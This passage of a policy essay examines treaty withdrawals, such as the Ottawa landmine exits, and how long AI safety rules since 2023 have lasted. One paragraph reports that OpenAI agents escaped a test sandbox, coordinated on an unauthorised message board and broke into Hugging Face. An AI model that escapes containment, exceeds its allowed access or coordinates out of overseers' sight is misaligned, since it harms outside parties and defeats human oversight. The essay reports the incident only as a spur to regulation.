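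The landmine treaty has still had a considerable effect. Members have destroyed more than 55 million mines, and 157 of the current 162 say they hold none, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026), which summarizes the campaign's latest annual monitoring report. Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. Myanmar and Syria, which are not members, accounted for about half of these casualties.

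A member may withdraw from the landmine treaty by sending notice, with a full explanation of its reasons, to the other members, the UN Secretary-General and the Security Council. Withdrawal takes effect after six months or, if the country is then at war, when the war ends.

### Five countries leave

Countries bordering Russia changed their foreign and defence policies after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. In March 2025 the defence ministers of the Baltic states and Poland recommended leaving the Ottawa Convention, and Finland's prime minister followed in April.

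| Country | Vote in parliament | Date of notice | Date of exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 66 to 14 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Lithuania | 107 to 0 | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 81 of 101 members in favour | 27 June 2025 | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | 157 to 18 | 10 July 2025 | 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 413 to 15 in the lower house, 84 to 1 in the Senate | 20 August 2025 | 20 February 2026 |

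Lithuania's vote to leave the landmine treaty needed only 85 members in favour, according to Meduza's *Lithuanian parliament votes to withdraw from landmine ban treaty* (2025). In Latvia, the opposition came from two parties, For Stability and Latvia First, according to The Baltic Times' *Saeima supports Latvia's withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). Estonia's vote followed similar decisions by its neighbours, according to Sytas's Reuters report, *Estonian parliament votes to withdraw from landmines treaty* (2025). Polish parties that could not agree on who should appoint judges did agree on leaving the treaty, with support from left to right in the lower house, according to Notes from Poland. Polskie Radio's *Senators vote to withdraw Poland from anti-landmine treaty* (2025) records a single senator against.

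The governments had to publish their reasons, which were broadly the same. Poland wrote in the United Nations' *Poland* (2025) that an enemy might exploit the "military asymmetry created by our legal and moral restraint". Lithuania gave more detail in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2025), arguing that mines combined with other obstacles would slow an invading army and wear down its soldiers, and that treaty membership had not protected Ukraine from Russian mines. Latvia pointed out in the United Nations' *Latvia* (2025) that it had obeyed the treaty for 20 years and had destroyed its last stocks in 2010. Finland, which has the longest border with Russia of these countries (1,340 kilometres, according to Newsday), wanted to bring mines back into its arsenal. Every government except Finland's also promised in its notice to keep observing the laws of war.

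The European Leadership Network's *Leaving the landmine ban treaty puts civilians at risk* argues that the exits were mostly a signal of determination and added little to these countries' defences. That may be true of some of them, but not of Poland or Finland. Poland plans to buy almost 15 million mines from its own manufacturers, and Finland plans to begin producing one million in 2028, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026).

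The exits then weakened domestic law. In 2026 a committee of Estonia's parliament proposed repealing a ban on transferring mines because the country had left the convention, according to Riigikogu's *The National Defence Committee initiated a Bill for allowing transfer of landmines*. The treaty had been the main reason for the ban, and no powerful group had another reason to defend it. No company in these countries earned much from the absence of mines, while Polish manufacturers could now earn money from making them.

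The withdrawal clause may also have led governments to leave sooner. It was meant to stop members from leaving during a war, when the temptation to use mines is strongest. But this means a government that expects to be attacked must leave beforehand, which gave Russia's neighbours a reason to withdraw while they were still at peace.

At their annual meeting in December 2025, the remaining members expressed "regret". *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, complained that the wording was too weak. None of the five countries that left faced any further penalty, and several delegations said they understood the security concerns. A foreign government is unlikely to punish an ally for preparing to defend itself, so L and q in the earlier calculation were both close to zero just as the gain from leaving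 had risen sharply.

The landmine treaty has kept most of its members. Lebanon, the Marshall Islands and Tonga joined during the same period, and no country outside Russia's neighbourhood has left. But many of the remaining members never expected to use mines, so their continued membership is weaker evidence of what the treaty can do.

### Ukraine's claimed suspension

Ukraine could not leave because it was already at war, so in July 2025 it told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), parliament had passed the suspension law within days and without public consultation. The law relied on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the main agreement on how treaties work.

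Article 62 lets a state escape a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if nobody foresaw the change, the old circumstances were an essential reason for joining, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. Ukraine could argue that it did not foresee a full-scale invasion when it ratified the treaty in 2005. The Lieber Institute's *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine’s Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* notes that Ukraine had already asked the other members, in 2016 and 2018, to find a solution for a member under attack.

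The case against Ukraine's position is stronger, because governments that banned mines "under any circumstances" and wrote a special rule for withdrawal in wartime had plainly foreseen war. Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* lists Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the members that formally objected. Members at the December 2025 meeting, which Ukraine did not attend, affirmed that the treaty does not allow suspension.

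The ruling changed little in practice. Mine Action Review's *Anti-Personnel Mines* accuses Ukraine of the most serious violations in the treaty's history for using, producing and storing mines, but stresses that Russia uses them on a far greater scale. By August 2026 Ukraine had not submitted a notice of withdrawal. The clause has kept Ukraine legally a member without stopping it from using mines. Its main practical value may come after the war, because Ukraine still has a legal duty to destroy its stocks and clear its land.

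### How often states leave, and who decides

Lawful withdrawal from treaties was common long before 2025. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer counted more than 1,500 withdrawals from 5,416 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, or about 25 a year. Ratifications far outnumbered withdrawals, though, and many governments left an old labour convention only because they had joined a newer version of it.

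Helfer argued that exit clauses work as insurance, because governments will accept more demanding obligations, or join in larger numbers, if they know they can leave when conditions change. A government can also threaten to leave in order to renegotiate the terms. But an exit clause makes it easier for later governments to leave, and these may be the governments a treaty is meant to bind.

A treaty can last even if its members can leave on short notice. A member of the Montreal Protocol can leave on one year's notice once it has belonged for a few years, and none has. A country that left would lose its legal trade in the controlled chemicals. The protocol also required relatively little sacrifice. Substitutes existed or were close, and the EPA's estimates in the 1980s put the benefits to Americans, mainly fewer skin cancers, at many times the cost of switching. It would have made sense for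 the United States to phase out CFCs even if few other countries had, so some of the rules might have lasted without a treaty.

The Paris Agreement of 2015 lies at the other extreme. Each country sets its own target for emissions and faces no penalty for missing it or for leaving. American presidents have joined and left on their own authority:

| Decision | Date | Took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama joined | September 2016 | November 2016 |
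| Donald Trump gave notice of withdrawal | November 2019 | 4 November 2020 |
| Joe Biden rejoined | 20 January 2021 | 19 February 2021 |
| Donald Trump gave notice again | January 2025 | 27 January 2026 |

Trump announced the first US withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in June 2017, but members could not give notice until three years after the agreement took effect. The delay kept the United States in for nearly all of his first term. For the second withdrawal, only the one-year notice period applied.

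Obama had joined the agreement without asking the Senate, where he could not have won the two-thirds majority that the constitution requires for a treaty. That made joining easy, but no senator had ever voted for the agreement. Senate approval would not necessarily have stopped Trump from leaving, because the constitution has no rule for leaving a treaty and presidents have generally acted alone. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the country out of the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved.

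American policy on landmines has been even easier to change, because the United States never joined the Ottawa Convention. In 2022, Biden limited the use of mines to the defence of South Korea. Abramson reports that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cancelled that policy with a memo on 2 December 2025.

Congress can make treaties harder to leave. Since December 2023 a law has barred presidents from taking the United States out of NATO without a two-thirds vote of the Senate or an act of Congress, though no court has tested it. The Montreal Protocol has no such protection in American law, but if a president left it, the phase-out schedules in the Clean Air Act and the AIM Act would still bind the EPA until Congress repealed them.

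## AI safety rules since 2023

The landmine treaty had been in force for more than 25 years before any member left it. Most AI safety rules date from 2023 or later, and governments and companies have already revoked, postponed or rewritten several of them.

The rules came out of two policy windows. The first opened in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT became widely used and hundreds of researchers and company heads warned that advanced AI might threaten human survival. It had mostly closed by the end of 2024. The second opened in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems during a test.

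The first window's rules ranged from statutes to company promises, so they offer a test of the claim in *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, November 2026) that the form of an instrument decides how long a protection lasts. The paper argues that governments can issue executive rules quickly and revoke them just as quickly, while statutes take longer to pass but endure.

### The American executive order

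President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It used the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and share the results of "red-team" tests, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule in September 2024 but never finished it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after it was signed.

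Parts of the Biden administration's 2023 AI policy survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and narrowed its mission. The organisations that Peters and Hogwood counted were also usually replaced. Legislators in California, and later in Congress, reused the 2023 policy's threshold of 10²⁶ calculations.

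### What companies promised

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, promised the Biden White House that they would let outside experts test their models before release. They faced no penalty if they broke the promise.

Anthropic went further that September, promising in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind what the models could do. It dropped this commitment in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

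A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue. The gain from dropping the pledge (G in the earlier calculation) rose as competitors caught up, and no outsider could impose a penalty. Still, the pledge lasted about 29 months, almost twice as long as Biden's order.

### California and Colorado

In 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener sponsored SB 1047, which covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such rules should be federal. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting that it judged models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were.

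Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and Wiener drew on their report for a new frontier AI bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish the methods they use to manage catastrophic risks. The law also requires companies to report safety incidents and protects employees who disclose safety concerns. It requires no audits and imposes no shutdown duty, which makes it much weaker than the vetoed bill.

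New York and Illinois later passed similar laws. Illinois restored one requirement that SB 53 had left out, annual independent audits, starting in 2028.

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's law, with reservations, in May 2024. It required companies that used AI to help decide on jobs, loans or housing to take reasonable care not to discriminate, and to assess their systems for that risk. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and the federal Justice Department then challenged it in court. Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before any judge had ruled, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) complained that the new version removes "many important safety and testing requirements".

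The replacement takes effect in January 2027. According to Gaikwad and colleagues, it gives consumers notice, correction and human review, but only the attorney general can enforce it. The original law never applied. The lawsuits probably hurried the replacement, though Polis and many companies had wanted the law changed since 2024.

### Canada's bill and the European AI Act

Canada's government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, as part of a larger privacy bill. Critics said the act left too much for ministers to decide later. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament. To challenge a decision that a federal computer system made about them, Canadians still rely on a Treasury Board directive, which the government can amend without a vote.

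The European Union's AI Act is the most ambitious statute of the first window. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start in stages. Since August 2025, companies that build general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have had to document them. For the most powerful models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

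The Act places separate duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The EU postponed them with an amending law known as the Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July. Stand-alone systems now have until 2 December 2027, and systems built into products such as medical devices have until August 2028 instead of August 2027.

Supporters of the delay had a reasonable case. The bodies that write technical standards were late, and some member states had not yet named the authorities that would check compliance, so companies did not know exactly what to do. But this meant that companies' duties were postponed because public bodies were late. American banks benefited similarly from unfinished rules after 2010.

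Enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models began on time. The duties fall on a small number of companies, and the Commission had published a code of practice in July 2025 explaining how to comply. Most leading developers signed it, but Meta refused. Enforcement is only four months old, so nobody can yet tell how firmly the Commission will use its powers.

### Does legal form decide how long a rule lasts?

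| Rule | Form | Adopted | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order | Executive order | October 2023 | Revoked January 2025 |
| Anthropic's pause pledge | Company policy | September 2023 | Dropped February 2026 |
| Colorado's AI law | State statute | May 2024 | Postponed, then replaced before it took effect |
| EU duties for high-risk systems | EU statute | 2024 | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
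| EU duties for general-purpose models | EU statute | 2024 | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State statute | September 2025 | In force |

The claim has some support here. Trump ended the executive order with a signature, and Anthropic could change its own policy without anyone else's approval. To postpone the European duties, the Commission had to propose a law and the European Parliament and member governments had to agree on it, which took about eight months. The duties are still law, with fixed dates.

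Gaikwad and colleagues describe statutory protection as "durable and slow". Colorado is plain evidence against that claim, but Europe's delay of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which they mention themselves, is a harder case. The duties have lasted in the sense that they are still law, but they have not yet been enforced or taken effect, and job applicants will wait more than three years from the Act's entry into force for the protection it promised.

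In the United States, federal agencies have had to list the AI systems they use since December 2020, a duty that has survived two changes of president. A 2024 memo also required agencies to tell people when AI had been used on their case and let them opt out. Its replacement in April 2025 removed both protections but kept human oversight and appeals. All of these rules came from the executive branch, so legal form cannot explain why some lasted and others did not. A more likely explanation is that a list helps officials manage their own systems, while notices create work for them and give outsiders grounds to complain.

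The study is mainly about how North Carolina governs the state's own AI systems, and it was not designed to settle the question of durability. It draws on interviews with nine members of an advisory council and 49 documents from 19 states. The passage on durability adds a few federal, European and Canadian examples, all about a person's right to learn of a decision and challenge it. Those rights have less wealthy opponents than rules that make companies test dangerous models.

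When a law's duties begin may matter as much as its form. SB 53 took effect three months after Newsom signed it. Colorado gave companies more than 20 months to prepare, and the EU gave them two or three years. Those delays gave opponents time to seek changes before anyone had benefited from the protections and had a personal reason to defend them. Social Security had the same problem before its first payments. But SB 53 also requires far less of companies, so these few cases cannot separate the effect of timing from that of compliance costs.

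A protection's legal form determines who must agree before it is removed. Repealing a statute requires a vote, which gives its defenders a chance to block the repeal, but they can still lose.

### Attempts to override state laws

American states passed one AI law in 2016 and 131 in 2024, according to a count Gaikwad and colleagues cite. Companies that operate nationwide would prefer a single rule, and since 2025 they and the Trump administration have tried several ways to get one through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

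| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Ten-year ban on state AI rules, in a budget bill | Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| Late 2025 | Similar measure in the annual defence bill | Failed |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot itself cancel a state law |
| March 2026 | White House framework asking Congress for one national standard | No law so far |
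| June 2026 | House draft freezing state laws on AI development for three years | Sponsors narrowed it |
| July 2026 | Proposed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement that federal rules override some state laws | Sent out for public comment |

The 99 to 1 vote shows how little support a ban had once senators had to vote on it separately. Republican governors had objected, as had Democrats. On 16 June 2026, legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress to oppose the proposed three-year freeze. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) counts 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent among them. Many of these legislators disagree about AI, but they all have an interest in keeping their power to legislate. Few reforms elsewhere had so many defenders already in office.

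The executive order puts pressure on states by setting up a Justice Department task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws, and by barring states with "onerous" laws from some federal broadband money. In February 2026 the White House also wrote to a leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican bill requiring AI developers to publish safety plans. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, then unseated a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote. One primary is weak evidence of how voters see AI, but it shows that a candidate could oppose the White House on this subject and still win.

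The case for one national rule is stronger than the record of failed attempts suggests. At a Washington panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who leads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, pointed out that some states require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the data they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He also said that small firms bear the heaviest costs of inconsistent rules. The association's claim that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035 deserves less weight, because it rests on the association's own assumptions about how fast companies would adopt AI.

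### The second window opens

Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift in Washington's mood to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. By early June, Trump had signed an order for voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

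Wide attention came in July, when OpenAI agents taking a hacking test escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research group that tests AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not authorised, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already published a draft AI bill in June. They introduced a shorter version, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July, days after the breach became known. In a release from Trahan's office, the Republican co-sponsor Erin Houchin called the breach "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors". Birkland's conditions for a disaster to affect policy were all present, since the public already cared,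 the cause was clear and organised groups had a bill to promote.

The quickest result was a voluntary accord, which the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed with Trump at the White House on 29 September. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), it leaves room for later regulation but relies mostly on voluntary steps, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. The promises of July 2023 were also voluntary, and a company that abandons the new accord faces no more legal risk than it would have for abandoning those.

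### OpenAI's request for regulation

OpenAI had asked for binding rules three weeks earlier, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He wanted common testing, independent assessment, stronger cybersecurity and incident reporting, and shared measures of progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human involvement. He also asked for international standards. The Council of Europe has a convention in this area, and the United States and China have agreed to talk.

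Lehane wrote that states should keep legislating until Congress acts. OpenAI endorsed four California bills that day, and he acknowledged that it had not previously supported some of them. Two years earlier, the company had opposed SB 1047.

OpenAI would benefit from the rules it asks for. Its agents had caused the summer's most embarrassing incident, and federal standards it helped design would be easier for it to accept than lawsuits or a ban on its most advanced work. A national law would also bind Anthropic, Google and xAI, so caution would not put OpenAI alone at a disadvantage. According to Broadband Breakfast's interview with the reporter Rebecca Kern, OpenAI and Anthropic had already helped shape the New York and Illinois laws, and a federal bill modelled on those laws would meet less resistance from the two companies.

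OpenAI's commercial interest does not make the proposals bad. Lehane wanted the rules to cover only a handful of rich laboratories and exempt start-ups, so they would do little to keep small competitors out. DuPont's support for limits on CFCs was also partly commercial, and the limits worked. But OpenAI's support could weaken once the public loses interest, and a blog post would not prevent that. DuPont cut back its work on CFC substitutes when the threat of regulation faded.

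### The FRONTIER Act, from ceiling to floor

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the July version of the bill. The bill's duties grow with the size of the company, and companies at each level must also meet the duties of the levels below.

| Developer | Who counts | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
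| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside body to assess risks continuously |

Companies that broke these rules could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The commerce secretary could also suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, for 45 days based on a preliminary finding or for a renewable 90 days based on a final one.

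In return, the July bill barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's summary listed the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. The bill was narrower than the June draft, which would have stopped states from regulating almost anything about how companies build AI models. But the July bar had no end date, while the June freeze would have expired after three years.

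Critics objected to the timing. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, pointed out that the ban on state rules would apply at once, while the private auditing market meant to replace them would take years to develop. Experience supports this worry. The bill gave officials 180 days to write its three main rules, and American bank regulators missed many similar deadlines under Dodd-Frank by years.

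The July bill also allowed its requirements to be weakened without another vote in Congress. A Commerce Department official could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending by rule, supposedly to keep them aimed at the companies that pose catastrophic risks. A sympathetic official could use this power to exempt most developers, much as the Federal Reserve relaxed the duties of mid-sized banks in 2019. Under a federal ceiling on state rules, states could not step in. The bill's main safeguard was that state attorneys general who signed up could enforce the federal duties themselves, so a president could not end all enforcement by telling federal lawyers to stop.

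On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a revised bill that replaces the federal ceiling on state laws with a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive. Weaker state laws would be overridden. The revised bill would also let federal officials order companies to fix inadequate safeguards and would add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement.

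A floor makes the arrangement more durable, because state rules would still apply if a later Congress or president weakened the federal ones. It also gives the industry much less in exchange for new duties, since companies would still have to follow stricter rules in some states. Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By the end of November she had not published the full text, and it was unclear who would decide whether a state law was more protective.

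### After the November elections

The elections of 3 November gave Democrats at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their choice. However, the question did not separate AI from data centres, which people often dislike for their noise and their use of electricity and water. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. Some of the anger that helped Democrats therefore had little to do with the safety of frontier models.

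Wiener, the author of both California bills, won a seat in the House, which gives AI safety a possible reform champion in Congress. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI safety caucus. The many proposals they can choose from include a ban on AI superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), backed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Representative Ted Lieu's proposal to require companies to keep a way of shutting their systems down. Signé's account of agenda and decision windows suggests that AI safety has reached the agenda but that the harder stage, decision, is still ahead.

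Democrats cannot pass a law alone. They are four votes short of the 60 they would normally need in the Senate, and far from the two thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto from Trump, who has resisted limits on the industry. The FRONTIER Act had not left its House committee by September 2026 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*), and Obernolte himself called the process "frustratingly slow". The bill will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

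At the December panel, Fiefia and Alan Butler, EPIC's director, did not expect a comprehensive federal law within a year, and Schruers doubted that any law would be comprehensive. Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in the coming session, when he will be in the state Senate, where the bill died.

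## International agreements on AI so far

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI law, so its AI safety rules depend mostly on support in the states. An external anchor, such as a treaty, could help protect those rules, but international agreements on AI provide almost none so far. The one treaty devoted to regulating AI was not yet in force in late 2026. The rest are summit declarations, arrangements for talks, and a new organisation that has announced no safety rules for its members.

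### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe, which is separate from the European Union, is an organisation of 46 states bound by the European Court of Human Rights. It began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared. Its members negotiated the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence with the EU and non-member countries such as the United States, Canada and Japan, and opened it for signature on 5 September 2024.

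The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), each member must:

- protect privacy, equality and human dignity when public authorities use AI;
- give people enough information to challenge a decision that relied heavily on AI, and a way to complain to an authority;
- tell people, where appropriate, that they are dealing with a machine;
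- identify and reduce risks to rights and democracy, and require tests before first use where appropriate;
- consider whether to ban or suspend particular uses of AI;
- appoint one or more independent bodies, with enough powers, expertise and resources, to oversee these duties.

The wording leaves governments a lot of discretion. Most duties are to "adopt or maintain measures", often qualified by "as appropriate", so a country could replace a strict law with a mild one and still plausibly claim to comply.

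Governments have even more freedom in how they apply the treaty to private companies, which build nearly all frontier AI. A member must apply the duties to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, it can apply the same duties or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* records that Norway and the EU chose to apply the same duties, while Ukraine chose other measures. A member can change its choice at any time.

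The convention also has large exemptions. It does not cover national defence, and members need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though these must still respect international law. It excludes research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would therefore not cover much of the safety testing inside AI companies. A government could argue that the exclusion does not apply to a test like the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, because that test affected outsiders.

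Members of the Council of Europe's AI convention will meet in a Conference of the Parties, which can recommend how to interpret the convention. Each member must report on its own compliance within two years of joining and periodically afterwards. Members settle disputes by negotiation. The convention provides for no inspectors or fines, and it gives the European Court of Human Rights no power to rule on breaches. A member can leave at any time with a little over three months' notice, which is shorter than the six months required by the withdrawal clause Britain wanted in the European Convention on Human Rights in 1950.

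### Who has joined, and what it changes at home

In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories: 15 Council of Europe states, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel, Uruguay and the EU as a bloc. China and Russia had not signed. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The convention enters into force three months or slightly more after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three Council of Europe states. The EU counts towards the five but not the three, so the convention cannot enter into force before February 2027.

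The United States signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024. Seven months later the Trump administration dropped the notice rule for federal agencies, which is hard to reconcile with the convention's duty to help people challenge decisions made with AI. But a country that has signed a treaty without ratifying it is only obliged not to defeat the treaty's purpose, so the other signatories had almost no legal claim.

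If the United States ratified the convention, it could use a reservation open to federal countries to limit its duties to the federal government. For the states, Washington would then only have to recommend the convention and encourage them to act on it. The convention would therefore not protect California's law from preemption.

The EU has gone further than any other signatory, declaring when it ratified the convention that it would apply it to companies through its AI Act. Ten weeks later, an amendment postponing the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems took effect. The delay does not conflict with the convention, which sets no dates for domestic rules.

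The convention would make repealing the AI Act harder to defend. Once it is in force, the EU's Court of Justice could in principle strike down an EU law that conflicts with it. But the court does this only when a treaty's wording is precise and unconditional, and the convention's wording rarely is. The EU could also change its declaration and pass a weaker law. For now the convention gives opponents of repeal a legal argument but adds very little to the penalty L in the earlier calculation.

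### Summit declarations since Bletchley

Governments have also made non-binding promises at a series of AI summits. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The signatories, which included the United States and China, promised to study the risks together and cooperate on safety. The meeting also led to a regular scientific report chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

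The most specific promises came at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and to say at what point a model's risks would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. In a separate statement, 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, but China did not join.

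The emphasis had changed by February 2025, when France hosted what it called the AI Action Summit. The final statement was mostly about making AI open, inclusive and sustainable. About 60 countries signed it, but the United States and Britain refused, for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned against excessive regulation. The British government complained that the text was too vague about global governance and did too little on national security. Days later Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

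India held the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration focused on spreading AI's benefits and giving poorer countries access to the technology. More than 80 countries endorsed it, including the United States and China.

The number of signatories rose as attention to safety fell. One reason may be that few countries have companies that build frontier models, while nearly all want affordable access to them. Each host also set its own agenda, and the public alarm of 2023 had faded.

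These promises have done little to hold anyone to a rule. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments but still dropped its own pause pledge in February 2026. The Seoul commitments did spread the practice of publishing safety frameworks, which California later made compulsory for the largest developers. Like the Basel accords, they helped give legislators a proposal ready to adopt.

### The United States and China

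An agreement between the United States and China would matter more than any other, because their companies build most of the leading models. In May 2026 the two governments said they would work together on AI guardrails, though The Next Web (2026) reported a month later that few details had emerged. President Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, with frontier AI near the top of the agenda, according to Asia Times (2026).

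The main result was a channel for the two governments to tell each other about AI incidents, along with continuing talks. Reports by Axios and Reuters show that the two sides described the talks differently. According to the American account, both governments agreed to call them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Beijing would say only that it valued Washington's use of the term, and its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be mostly one of vocabulary, since the American government now often says "super intelligence" when it means AI in general, and its broadcaster, the Voice of America, uses "SI" the same way. But each side remains free to decide what the talks cover.

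Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin argue in the Slovenian newspaper Delo that the more basic problem is that neither government gets the information it would need to pass on. No American federal law requires companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The White House accord sets no reporting deadlines and does not require companies to notify a regulator. The federal centre that tests AI models has a budget of about $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one.

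China's government has far more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies. Some of these lack technical staff, and many of the best specialists work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's models or internal logs.

For now, much of the mandatory incident reporting in the United States happens under state laws of the kind the Trump administration has tried to override. The channel gives federal officials a reason to want their own reporting law, but it does not oblige them to pass one or to keep an existing one.

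Trump and Xi met again in China in November, around the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks included this. Xi and President Biden had agreed more narrowly in November 2024 that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included that in its published account of the meeting.

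The new understanding covers many more decisions, but it has no written text, so it is unclear what being "involved" means. An officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation might count as involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on such recommendations. A later president could abandon the understanding without announcing it, and might not know its terms. During the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence.

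### The World AI Cooperation Organization

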